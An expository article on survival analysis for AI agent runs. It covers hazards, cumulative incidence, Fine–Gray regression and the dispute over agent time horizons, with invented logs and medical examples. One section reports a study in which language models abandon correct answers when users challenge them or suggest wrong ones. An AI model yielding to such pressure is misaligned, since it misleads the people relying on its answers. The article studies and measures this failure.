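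The measure of success may partly explain why that result seems to favour long windows. Podolinsky and colleagues counted an alarm as early if it came at or before the failure. They required no minimum notice, and an alarm at the first step of a failed run counted as much as one just before the mistake. This measure suits a label that raises the score from the start of every failed run. The plasma study also accepted very early alarms on disruptive discharges, but it counted false alarms too, and the whole-run label did badly on that count. On DIII-D and EAST, successful alarms with that label came a median of more than a second before the disruption, and scores often rose early in normal discharges as well.

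## Cause-specific hazard, the failure rate among episodes still running

In the invented log, 20% of the episodes still running at the start of the last block, steps 31–40, failed in that block (48 of 240). That is twice the rate for steps 11–20 (80 of 800). The failure count peaks in steps 11–20, so an engineer who looked only at counts might pick that block as the most dangerous part of a run.

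The cause-specific hazard takes account of this. It is the probability of failing at a step among the episodes still running just before it. If *T* is the step at which an episode ends, the hazard at step *t* is

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t*, and the ending is a failure | *T* ≥ *t*).

The estimated hazard is the number of failures at that step divided by the size of the risk set. "Cause-specific" means the numerator counts only one kind of ending, so success has its own hazard. The table treats each block of ten steps as one unit of time.

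| Steps (invented log) | At risk | Failures | Failure hazard | Success hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 15% |
| 11–20 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 30% |
| 21–30 | 480 | 72 | 15% | 35% |
| 31–40 | 240 | 48 | 20% | 30% |

The failure hazards match the ten-step risks in the previous section because each of those windows covered exactly one block. A hazard is defined per unit of time, so its value depends on the unit. If both hazards were constant within each block, the failure hazard would be about 0.6% per step in the first block and 2.7% per step in the last. Dividing the last block's 20% by ten gives 2%, which is too low because half of the block's episodes leave before it ends.

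### One row per episode and step

To fit a hazard, an analyst splits each episode into rows, one for every step at which it was still running. A row holds a 1 if the episode failed at that step and a 0 otherwise. If each block of the invented log counts as one step, an episode that fails in the second block gives two rows, a 0 and then a 1. An episode that succeeds in the third block gives three rows of 0, and one that exhausts its budget gives four. The whole log becomes 2,520 rows, of which 250 hold a 1.

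A logistic regression on these rows then estimates

log(*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))) = α*t* + β*x*,

where α*t* is a separate term for each step and *x* is something known about the episode, such as whether its last tool call returned an error. Without *x*, the fitted hazards are exactly 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. With it, β shifts the odds of failure by the same factor at every step. If an error doubles the odds, a hazard of 10% becomes 18%, and a hazard of 20% becomes 33%.

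The method does not require the rows to be independent, even though several come from the same episode. Ignoring other endings, the probability of failing at step 3 is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × *h*(3), which is the product of the three row probabilities. Estimating a separate term for each of 40 steps requires failures at every step, so when failures are few, analysts group the steps into blocks or fit a smooth curve.

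A successful episode and one whose record breaks off both appear in these rows as a run of zeros with nothing after it. Treating success as censoring is correct for the hazard, which concerns only episodes still running. A successful episode is no longer running, so we don't have to assume anything about how it would have continued. We need the assumption of independent censoring from the first section only for records that break off.

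Converting this hazard into a risk as if failure were the only way an episode could end gives a result that is too high, as with the 32% forecast in the previous section. Multiplying the four chances of not failing and subtracting the product from 1 gives a 41.9% risk by step 40 instead of 25.0%. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues, 2020) explains for medical data that a single cause-specific hazard no longer determines the probability of an event once other events compete with it. Two agents with the same failure hazard can fail in different shares of their episodes, because the one that finishes its tasks sooner has less time in which to fail.

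Andersen and colleagues also warn against backdating an event. Some medical studies require two diagnoses of diabetes at least 30 days apart and then date the disease from the first, so whether a patient counts as ill on that day depends on a later diagnosis. The decisive errors in the first section are also known only in hindsight. Analysts can still calculate their hazard afterwards to describe when these errors occur, but a live monitor cannot identify which episodes have already left the risk set.

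### Agents that can take a smaller reward early

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies this regression to a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat immediately or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, a language-model agent either waits or takes one marshmallow, which ends the episode and counts as the event. An agent that waits through all 20 steps gets two. Under the prompt's rules, the agent may take the marshmallow at any time, so doing so is a failure only in the sense that the agent ends up with less than it could have had.

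The researchers ran 84,540 episodes with models from eight families, all released in 2025 or earlier. They tested each model under 64 conditions, varying whether agents could see one another's choices, what age (child, adult, senior or none) and how strong a liking for marshmallows the prompt assigned them, and whether they had to use a self-questioning tool before acting. Agents claimed early in 14,025 episodes, or 16.6%. The paper reports 17.6%, apparently because it averages over combinations of model and condition instead of over episodes.

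In that average, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and the hazard over the other 19 steps averaged about 0.7% per step. The assigned age had the largest effect. Relative to an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. The child persona would raise a hazard of 1% to about 8%. Having to use the self-questioning tool raised the odds by a tenth, and seeing the other agents made no detectable difference.

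The regression uses the same step terms for every model, so it assumes that their hazards follow the same pattern over time and differ only in level. The study's plots contradict this. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite claimed mostly in the first two or three steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's hazard peaked early and rose again in the last six steps. The pooled regression's forecast would be too low for Llama at the end. Separate step terms for each model would fix this, and 84,540 episodes are enough data for most of the models, although GPT-4o-mini claimed only about 15 times.

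Claiming is the only way to end an episode early here, so no competing ending complicates the step from hazard to risk.

The conditions in the regression are all fixed before the episode starts. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a companion paper, uses the same kind of model. It plots features that change during the episode, such as how many peers have claimed and how many questions the agent asks, but doesn't include them in the model. An operator who wants to update a forecast during an episode needs a model that includes such features, and these are harder to interpret.

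### Does a long history of drift protect a dialogue?

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses such features in hazard models of dialogues. A language model first answers a question correctly, and the user then challenges it in up to eight follow-up prompts. The user may ask whether the model is sure, claim expertise, suggest a wrong answer or insist that most people disagree. The event is the first answer inconsistent with the original correct one, and time is measured in turns. The data cover 36,951 turns by nine models, starting from 700 questions in 39 subjects.

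Li and colleagues measured how abruptly a conversation changes by converting each prompt into a vector and taking the cosine distance between consecutive prompts, which they call prompt-to-prompt drift. Because the follow-ups come from eight templates, this drift largely reflects which template followed which. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far in the conversation.

Li and colleagues fitted several kinds of survival model. A Cox model multiplies a common hazard at each turn by a factor that depends on the features. An accelerated failure time model stretches or shrinks the time to failure. In both, abrupt prompts were bad for consistency. For GPT-4o, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of about 4.7, and the accelerated failure time model shortened the expected time to failure to 0.15 of its length. Cumulative drift appeared to lengthen the time to failure, by a factor of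 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model. They conclude that models adapt to a drifting conversation and that the agreement between the two methods rules out a statistical artefact.

There is reason to doubt this. Cosine distances are never negative, so cumulative drift never decreases as a conversation continues. Suppose that each prompt after the first adds 0.4 and that drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 3 has then accumulated 0.8, and one that lasts all eight turns has accumulated 2.8. Conversations with more cumulative drift would last longer, but only because longer conversations have more time to drift.

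The accelerated failure time model is vulnerable to this because it uses one summary of drift for each whole conversation, and the paper does not specify whether the summary stops at the failure. If it stops there, the model will tend to show a protective effect where none exists. If it covers all eight prompts, the mechanical link disappears, but the model then uses prompts sent after a failure to explain it. Andersen and colleagues describe the medical version, called immortal time bias, in a study of lithium and dementia. Counting people as lithium patients from the start because they took the drug later overestimates how long patients survive, since they had to live long enough to receive a prescription. The remedy is to update the feature as time passes and compare only people at the same point.

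The Cox model compares conversations at the same turn, so the growth of cumulative drift cannot produce the effect by itself, but selection still can. An invented example has 100 sturdy conversations that never fail, 100 fragile ones, and two versions of the next prompt. The version with a large jump in topic makes 80 of the fragile conversations fail, and the version with a small jump makes 20 fail. Both versions are followed by the same prompt, which half of the remaining fragile conversations fail. The hazard at that prompt is 10 in 120, or 8%, after the large jump and 40 in 180, or 22%, after the small one. The history with more drift looks protective, although no model has adapted to anything.

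The two methods can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence. The paper also reports a median survival of 4.2 turns for conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift and more than 7.8 turns for low-risk ones, which is the opposite of a protective effect. Its table gives different medians for each fitted model, so the groups may be based on predicted risk and mislabeled as cumulative drift.

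An experimenter could test adaptation by writing the conversation history instead of relying on conversations that have lasted without a failure. They would give the same model the same question with a prepared transcript that contains either much drift or little, and in which all the earlier answers are correct. They would then send the same next prompt in both cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) names injected histories as one of the few designs in this literature that support causal claims.

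Cumulative drift can still be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, and raised false alerts in 19% of the 52 that stayed consistent. A feature can help a monitor predict failure without causing it, as long as the monitor calculates the feature only from past turns. But an operator who deliberately changed the subject to make the model more robust would be relying on the causal interpretation of the effect, which is the part of the result with the weakest support.

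### Why the pooled hazard can fall while no run gets safer

In the delayed-reward study, the share of an agent's peers who have already claimed can never fall, but the average share among agents still waiting sometimes fell. According to the paper, this happened because agents who had seen many claims were more likely to claim and leave, so those who remained had seen fewer.

The same thing happens to the hazard. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, and episodes end early only when it fails. Half of the tasks are hard. The agent fails at a constant rate of 20% per step on the hard tasks and 2% per step on the rest.

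| Step (invented mixture) | Hard tasks still running | Easy tasks still running | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 341 | 2.4% |

The pooled hazard falls by more than half in ten steps because the hard tasks leave the risk set faster. For someone who does not know which kind of task is running, 4.5% is the correct forecast at step 10. But the 67 hard tasks still running are as likely to fail at each step as they were at the beginning, so the falling hazard does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it runs, or justify ending monitoring after step 10.

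When episodes can also succeed, the pooled hazard can rise for a similar reason. Suppose that in each block the agent completes half of the easy tasks still running and fails 2% of them, while it completes 5% of the hard tasks still running and fails 15%. If there are equal numbers of each at the start, the pooled failure hazard rises from 8.5% in the first block to 12.7% in the fourth, because the easy tasks finish early and leave mostly hard ones. The rise from 5% to 20% in the invented log could be partly or wholly due to this effect, or the agent could be getting worse as its runs get longer. Separating these explanations would require information about the tasks, which the log does not contain.

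*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls the per-step hazard of agent runs marginal, meaning that it is averaged over all the histories that have survived so far. It cites the coding agent SWE-agent as a case where a run's own history matters. Running on GPT-4, SWE-agent eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after an edit had failed. A failed edit may confuse the agent, or edits may fail more often in files that are hard to edit. In the first case, the operator might restart the agent after a failed edit, but in the second, the restarted agent would face the same difficult file.

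Differences in task difficulty can also make a monitor look better than it is. Adding task features to the regression helps to the extent that they capture difficulty, but running the same task many times is more reliable because it keeps difficulty the same. In 1,000 runs of one of the hard tasks in the mixture, about 200 would fail at the first step, 160 of the remaining 800 at the second and 128 of the remaining 640 at the third, so the estimated hazard would stay at 20%.

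### The dispute about time horizons

Most work on whether agents become safer as an episode goes on has used a different kind of data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, records how long skilled people need for each of its tasks and how often an agent succeeds at it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard explains the decline in success on longer tasks. Under this hypothesis, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need, so success falls exponentially with task length and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The idea is that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which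 the agent must complete. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

This hazard is expressed per minute of human task time, not per agent step. A half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a hazard of about 1.2% per human minute, but nobody recorded the minute or step at which a run went wrong. Each attempt supplies only a task length and a result, so the hazard is inferred by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, and it should not be used in a step-by-step monitor.

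Human performance did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought. He noted that a mixture of people with different abilities could produce this pattern, and added in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

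Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which

success(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The scale *s* sets how long tasks can be before success drops, and the shape *k* determines whether the hazard stays constant (*k* = 1), falls (*k* < 1) or rises (*k* > 1). Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every agent. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), saying that the consistency of these estimates had convinced him. He puts *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

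The shape strongly affects predictions away from the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete 6% of four-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With *k* at 0.6, it would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would shrink to three seconds. Ord doubts that anyone can know this last figure. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

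The uniformity that persuaded Ord is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents attempted largely the same tasks. If tasks of a given length differ in difficulty, every agent's hazard will appear to fall, as the pooled hazard did in the mixture above.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint from November that is separate from the Terminal-Bench study by Zhao and colleagues, makes this objection precise. Its model gives each task its own multiplier of the hazard, with the same distribution of multipliers at every task length. For any within-task shape *k* at least as large as the fitted Weibull shape, some version of this model reproduces the fitted shape exactly. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because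 they give identical curves. In one simulation with a constant hazard within every task, a Weibull fit to the pooled results returned a shape of 0.53.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the curve lacks. If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and never at others, two runs of a task will always have the same outcome, so agreement between runs indicates how much the tasks differ. Zhao uses this to estimate *k*. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that two runs both succeed at a task of length *t* equals the chance that one run succeeds at one of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*, because two runs double the total hazard of a task, and so does multiplying its length by 2^(1/*k*).

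| Hazard within a task | *k* | Two successes on a 30-minute task are as likely as one success on a task of |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 120 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 42 minutes |

If the hazard rises during a run, one long run has a higher risk of failure than two short ones of the same total length, so a single task with the same risk as the two short ones is shorter than an hour.

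Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. No agent's 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. Many of the intervals for the strongest agents, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard.

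| Data used | TH1.0: agents with a clearly rising hazard | TH1.1: agents with a clearly rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For the second row, Zhao compared runs that started in separate batches, because runs launched together may agree for the wrong reason, such as a shared server fault. That makes tasks look more different from one another than they are and pushes the estimate towards a rising hazard. The TH1.0 result held in this comparison. The third row is more worrying because the result disappeared for every strong agent in TH1.1 when Zhao left out tasks whose human times were only estimates. The preprint does not establish why.

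The data cannot verify several remaining assumptions. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the choice of which tasks to run again must not distort that spread. In one calculated example, selecting tasks by both difficulty and length raised the estimate of 1/*k* to 1.73 when the true value was 1. The conclusion about direction requires METR's log-logistic curve for success across tasks, but not a Weibull hazard within tasks. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

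The largest assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't be used to check this. For example, an agent might have a constant 1% chance of failing per step, and need 10 steps for a 10-minute task but 300 for a 100-minute one. Its hazard per human minute would then be about 1% on the short task and 3% on the long one. An analyst measuring time in human minutes would find a rising hazard even though the risk per step is constant.

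Zhao's better-supported finding is therefore that the time-horizon curves do not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, and Ord's change of mind in 2026 went further than the data allowed. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker because it depends on assumptions that could fail. To test them, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, where each longer version begins with the shorter one. To estimate a hazard per agent step, evaluators would also need to record when each run failed, which METR's success curves do not show.

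## Cumulative incidence, the share of episodes that have failed by a given step

An operator about to start 1,000 episodes may want to know how many of them will have failed by step 40. The target for this question is the cumulative incidence of failure,

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*, and the ending is a failure),

where *T* is again the step at which an episode ends. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), a machine-learning paper on data with competing endings, treats this curve as the primary quantity of interest. A model can learn the curve directly or build it from hazards, and building it from hazards makes clear how successes affect the number of failures.

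### The curve as a sum over steps

To fail at step 13, an episode must first get through 12 steps without ending in any way. The probability of failing at exactly step *u* is therefore the failure hazard *h*(*u*) multiplied by *R*(*u*), the probability that the episode is still running just before that step. The incidence is the sum of these products:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*u*) × *R*(*u*), for *u* from 1 to *t*, with

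*R*(*u*) = (1 − *q*(1)) × (1 − *q*(2)) × … × (1 − *q*(*u* − 1)).

Here *q* is the total hazard of ending, the sum of the hazards of failure, success and every other ending. A higher success hazard therefore lowers the cumulative incidence of failure by making *R* smaller.

| Steps (invented log) | Still running at the start | Failure hazard | Failures added | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
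| 1–10 | 100% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 11–20 | 80% | 10% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 15% | 7.2% | 20.2% |
| 31–40 | 24% | 20% | 4.8% | 25.0% |

The same sum with the success hazard gives 15.0%, 39.0%, 55.8% and 63.0%. At step 40, the two curves and the 12% of episodes still running add up to 100%. One minus the failure curve is then 75%, which is higher than the 63% success rate because it includes the unfinished episodes. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes the same point about medical data, where one minus the incidence of one event is not the probability of avoiding every event.

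Replacing the hazards in the formula with the observed ratios gives the Aalen–Johansen estimator. *High-Dimensional Variable Selection and Prediction under Competing Risks* (2017) gives a version in counts, in which *R* is a product that uses endings of all kinds. If no record breaks off before step *t*, the estimate is the number of failures by that step divided by the number of episodes, here 250/1,000.

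The estimator becomes useful when some records are cut off. In the earlier coin-toss variant of the log, 60 of the 120 episodes running at step 40 continued, and 15 of those failed by step 50. The hazard for steps 41–50 is 15/60, or 25%. Since 12% of all episodes were still running at step 40, this block adds 3 points and brings the incidence to 28.0%. Dividing the 265 observed failures by 1,000 would give 26.5%, which would be correct only if none of the 60 cut-off episodes would have failed in that block.

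Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, apply the formula to 25,170 stays in intensive care. The stays ended in discharge home (69.0%), transfer to another facility (21.4%) or death in hospital (6.1%). The researchers censored stays at 28 days, much as a budget cuts off an agent's episode, and also censored the 1.0% of patients who left against medical advice. Leaving also ends a stay, so it would be better treated as a fourth outcome, though so few cases can hardly change the curves.

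To include features of each case, an analyst can fit one regression per ending to the rows described in the previous section and use the fitted hazards in the sum. Meir and Gorfine warn against using continuous-time software when many cases end at the same step, as agent episodes do. In their simulation with 2,000 cases, nine time points and two kinds of ending, the standard continuous-time method gave substantially biased baseline hazards. With separate logistic regressions, an episode's hazards for the different endings can add up to more than 100% at the same step, so an analyst should check for this before computing *R*.

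### When successes count as censoring

The inflated 41.9% in the previous section comes from treating successes as censoring and taking one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls a common mistake. The error grows with time. At the ends of the four blocks, this calculation gives 5.0%, 14.5%, 27.3% and 41.9%.

Repeating the calculation for success, with failures treated as censored, reveals the mistake. It gives 72.9% by step 40, so the failure and success figures add up to 114.8%, even though no episode can both fail and succeed.

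The error can be much larger in small samples. In an example from *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, five patients have hip replacements. Three later have their implants replaced, and the other two die with theirs in place. The true share of replaced implants is 60%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%. If both deaths come before the last replacement, only one patient is still at risk when it happens, so the estimated hazard is 1/1 and the estimated chance of keeping an implant falls to zero.

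The 41.9% estimates what statisticians call the net risk, which is seldom what an operator needs to know. In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) distinguish the risk of an event in the world as it is from the net risk, which is the risk if something had eliminated the competing events. For the invented log, the net risk is the share of episodes that would have failed by step 40 if success could not end an episode.

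Even for that question, 41.9% is correct only if the 630 successful episodes, had they continued, would have failed at the same rate as the episodes that did continue. An analyst can relax this independence assumption by comparing only episodes with the same recorded history, but cannot test either version from the log because no successful episode continued. The assumption is doubtful here because easy tasks may finish first. In that case, the successful episodes would probably have failed less often than the rest, and the net risk would be below 41.9%. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026) reports that several statisticians advise estimating only observable quantities.

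Young and colleagues use infections caught in hospital, where discharge is a competing event, to illustrate another difficulty. The net risk here is the risk of infection if every patient stayed in hospital, even after recovering. Hospitals almost never keep recovered patients, so the data contain few or no examples of them. Likewise, a log of agents that stop when they finish contains no episodes in which an agent kept working on a completed task.

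The net risk also depends on the order of events within a block. The Kaplan–Meier calculation counts all 1,000 episodes as at risk of the first 50 failures, but if the 150 successes in that block came just before the failures, only 850 episodes would be at risk. Young and colleagues use this successes-first order in their formulas. Applying it to all four blocks raises the net risk from 41.9% to 55.7%, while the cumulative incidence stays at 25.0%.

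### A lower hazard with more failures

How quickly an agent finishes its tasks can matter more than its failure hazard. Consider two invented agents with constant hazards. At each step, A fails with probability 0.02 and succeeds with probability 0.08, while B fails with probability 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.01. With constant hazards, the sum over *K* steps simplifies to

*F*(*K*) = (*h*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*).

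The fraction *h*/*q* is the share of endings that are failures, and the second factor is the share of episodes that have ended by step *K*.

| Invented agents | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hazard per step | 2% | 1% |
| Hazard of any ending per step | 10% | 2% |
| Failed by step 10 | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| Failed by step 40 | 19.7% | 27.7% |
| Failed eventually, without a limit | 20% | 50% |
| Largest budget with at most 10% failed | 6 steps | 11 steps |

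B's failure hazard is half of A's, and B fails less often in the first ten steps. But 82% of B's episodes are still running after step 10, compared with 35% of A's, so B has many more chances to fail later. From step 23 on, a larger share of B's episodes than of A's has failed.

The ratio of the two hazards is not enough for a forecast either. Bouke compares B's hazards with a process in which both hazards are 0.10. In each case half of the endings are failures, but the faster process has a ten-step risk of 44.6%, compared with 9.1% for B. (His paper prints the second figure as 9.2%, apparently because of rounding.)

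He also solves the formula for the largest budget that keeps the incidence at or below a tolerance ε:

*K*max = ln(1 − ε*q*/*h*) / ln(1 − *q*), rounded down.

At a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 6.58 steps for A and 11.05 for B, which round down to 6 and 11. No limit is needed if the tolerance is at least *h*/*q*. At 20%, A can run indefinitely, but B must stop after 25 steps.

A completes 37% of its tasks within its permitted 6 steps, while B completes only 10% within its permitted 11, so the longer budget does not make B the better agent. The tolerance applies to a single episode. Across ten independent episodes of A with 6 steps each, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Episodes that share a server or a kind of task may not be independent, and the chance could then be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

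Safe stops lower the incidence without changing the failure hazard. If B also stopped safely with probability 0.03 at each step, its 40-step incidence would fall from 27.7% to 17.4%. Its success rate would fall by the same amount, because some of the stopped episodes would have succeeded.

The budget formula requires hazards that stay constant over the episode and do not change with the budget. The invented log does not meet the first condition, so an operator has to read its limit from the curve, where 10 steps is the longest recorded budget with an incidence of at most 10%. The second condition fails if A hurries when told it has only 6 steps. If its failure hazard rose from 0.02 to 0.03, its 6-step incidence would be 13.7%, above the intended maximum of 10%. Shortening the budget to 3 steps would satisfy the formula at the new hazard, but the agent might then hurry even more. The only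 reliable check is to run the agent under the budget it will have in use.

### The Fine–Gray model

Comparing A and B requires both of their hazards. An analyst who wants to know how one feature, such as prompt length, relates to the share of failed episodes may prefer a single coefficient. In 1999, Fine and Gray proposed a regression that provides one. It models the subdistribution hazard, the probability of failing at a step among all episodes that have not yet failed, including those that have already succeeded. As *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains, a case with a competing event, here a success, stays in the risk set forever, as if its time to failure were infinite.

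| Steps (invented log) | Still running | Already succeeded | Fine–Gray risk set | Subdistribution hazard | Cause-specific hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 11–20 | 800 | 150 | 950 | 8.4% | 10% |
| 21–30 | 480 | 390 | 870 | 8.3% | 15% |
| 31–40 | 240 | 558 | 798 | 6.0% | 20% |

This risk set gives the correct incidence because it shrinks only when an episode fails, even though 558 of the 798 episodes in the last row can no longer fail. The chance of not failing is 950/1,000 in the first block, 870/950 in the second, 798/870 in the third and 750/798 in the fourth. These fractions multiply to 750/1,000, and one minus that is the incidence, 25.0%.

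*On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) connects the two hazards through a reduction factor, the share of the Fine–Gray risk set that is still running. In the last block, this share is 240/798, or 30%, and multiplying it by the cause-specific hazard of 20% gives a subdistribution hazard of 6.0%. The subdistribution hazard falls over the last three blocks while the cause-specific hazard doubles, so someone who mistook the subdistribution hazard for the failure rate among running episodes would wrongly conclude that late steps were getting safer.

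The regression multiplies the subdistribution hazard by e^(β*x*), where *x* is the feature. A positive β means a higher incidence at every step, but e^β is not the ratio of failure rates among running episodes. One of the two ratios can be above 1 while the other is below 1. For example, B's cause-specific hazard is half of A's at every step. Its subdistribution hazard is also half of A's at step 1, but it is higher than A's from step 10 onwards and about 15 times as high at step 40, when hardly any of A's episodes are still running.

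A Fine–Gray model with one coefficient would reduce this pattern to a single number. Putter and colleagues note that proportionality typically cannot hold for both kinds of hazard at once. *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Transformation Models for the Cumulative Incidence* (2016) presents a family of incidence models that allow the ratio to vary over time, but these lose some of the simplicity of a single coefficient.

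Fine–Gray is convenient because it links a feature directly to the incidence. This is a better argument for it than the objection, reported in *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials*, that hazard regression is inadequate because it censors competing events. As the previous section explained, that censoring does no harm when the target is the hazard. Andersen and colleagues explain that this is because the likelihood splits into a separate factor for each ending.

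That convenience is lost when an operator updates the forecast during an episode. At step 20, the 20-step risk for a running episode is 120/480, or 25%, but the Fine–Gray risk set also includes the 390 successes, which lowers the figure to 120/870, or 13.8%. Putter and colleagues point out that analysts would have to re-estimate the model at each step where they want a forecast. For agents that run under supervision, it is usually better to fit a hazard for each ending, because an analyst can combine the same fitted hazards into an incidence from any starting step, as long as the features stay fixed.

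### Hazards for causes, incidence for prognosis?

Medical statisticians often recommend studying hazards to find causes and using incidence for prognosis. Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2020), in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*, follow this advice in a study of HIV patients in East Africa, who may die or drop out of care. They use cause-specific hazards to look for risk factors and incidence curves to give individual patients a prognosis.

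Young and colleagues do not accept either kind of hazard as a routine measure of a causal effect. Even if an experimenter randomly assigns episodes to two prompts, the prompts may change which episodes are still running at step 20. A difference in hazard at that step may then come from comparing different kinds of episode, as with the sturdy and fragile conversations in the previous section. A difference in incidence avoids this problem because it compares all the episodes that started. They call that difference the total effect. They call a difference in net risk a direct effect, because it excludes any effect that works through the competing event.

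Their example is a trial in which 125 men with prostate cancer received high-dose oestrogen and 127 received a placebo. Prostate cancer killed 26 men in the oestrogen group and 35 in the placebo group, and other causes killed 63 and 54, so 89 men died in each group. The oestrogen group's five-year risk of death from prostate cancer was 0.76 to 0.78 times that of the placebo group, depending on the method, and its risk of death from other causes was 1.19 to 1.28 times as high.

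The apparent protection may have come partly from men dying of something else first. The direct effect, which is meant to exclude this influence, was closer to none, with estimated ratios of 0.91 and 0.98. All of the confidence intervals included 1, so the trial is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about oestrogen. An agent update could produce the same pattern if it made every run stop safely at the first step, which would reduce both failures and successes to zero. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event. For an agent, this means reporting the incidence of success and of safe stops alongside that of failure.

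Bühler, Cook and Lawless (2022), in *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials*, agree that the main comparison in a randomised trial should use quantities such as incidence, but they argue that researchers need the hazards of *all* the endings to understand what produced a difference. If an operator replaced A with B, for example, the 40-step incidence would rise by 8 points even though the failure hazard halved, because the success hazard would fall from 0.08 to 0.01. Using incidence for the main comparison and hazards to explain it seems sensible for agents too, as long as nobody takes a hazard ratio alone as proof that a change made an agent safer.

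Bühler and colleagues also adopt the rule "stick to the real world", which counts against direct effects that depend on impossible interventions, such as preventing all deaths from other causes. With agents, whether this objection applies depends on which ending is removed. An evaluator can disable an agent's option to stop safely, rerun the same tasks and count the failures. This measures the risk without safe stops and needs no independence assumption. Success is harder to remove, because an agent that has finished its task has nothing left to fail at unless someone gives it another task.

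## Remaining time until failure

An operator watching an agent at step 20 may ask how many steps are left before it fails. In the invented log, half of the episodes still running at step 20 succeed by step 40, and a successful episode never fails. *Inference for cumulative incidences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials* (Deng, Han and Zhou, 2025) sets the failure time to infinity when another event prevents the failure. Every episode then has a failure time, but the average is infinite if even one episode succeeds.

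A finite number of steps must therefore answer a narrower question. Four different quantities are commonly called the time to failure.

| Quantity (invented log) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to any ending, counted up to step 40 | 10 × (1,000 + 800 + 480 + 240) / 1,000 | 25.2 steps |
| Time to failure among episodes that failed by step 40 | (50 × 10 + 80 × 20 + 72 × 30 + 48 × 40) / 250 | 24.7 steps |
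| Time to failure if success could not end an episode, counted up to step 40 | 10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.855 + 0.727) | 35.3 steps |
| Steps lost to failure, out of 40 | (50 × 30 + 80 × 20 + 72 × 10) / 1,000 | 3.8 steps |

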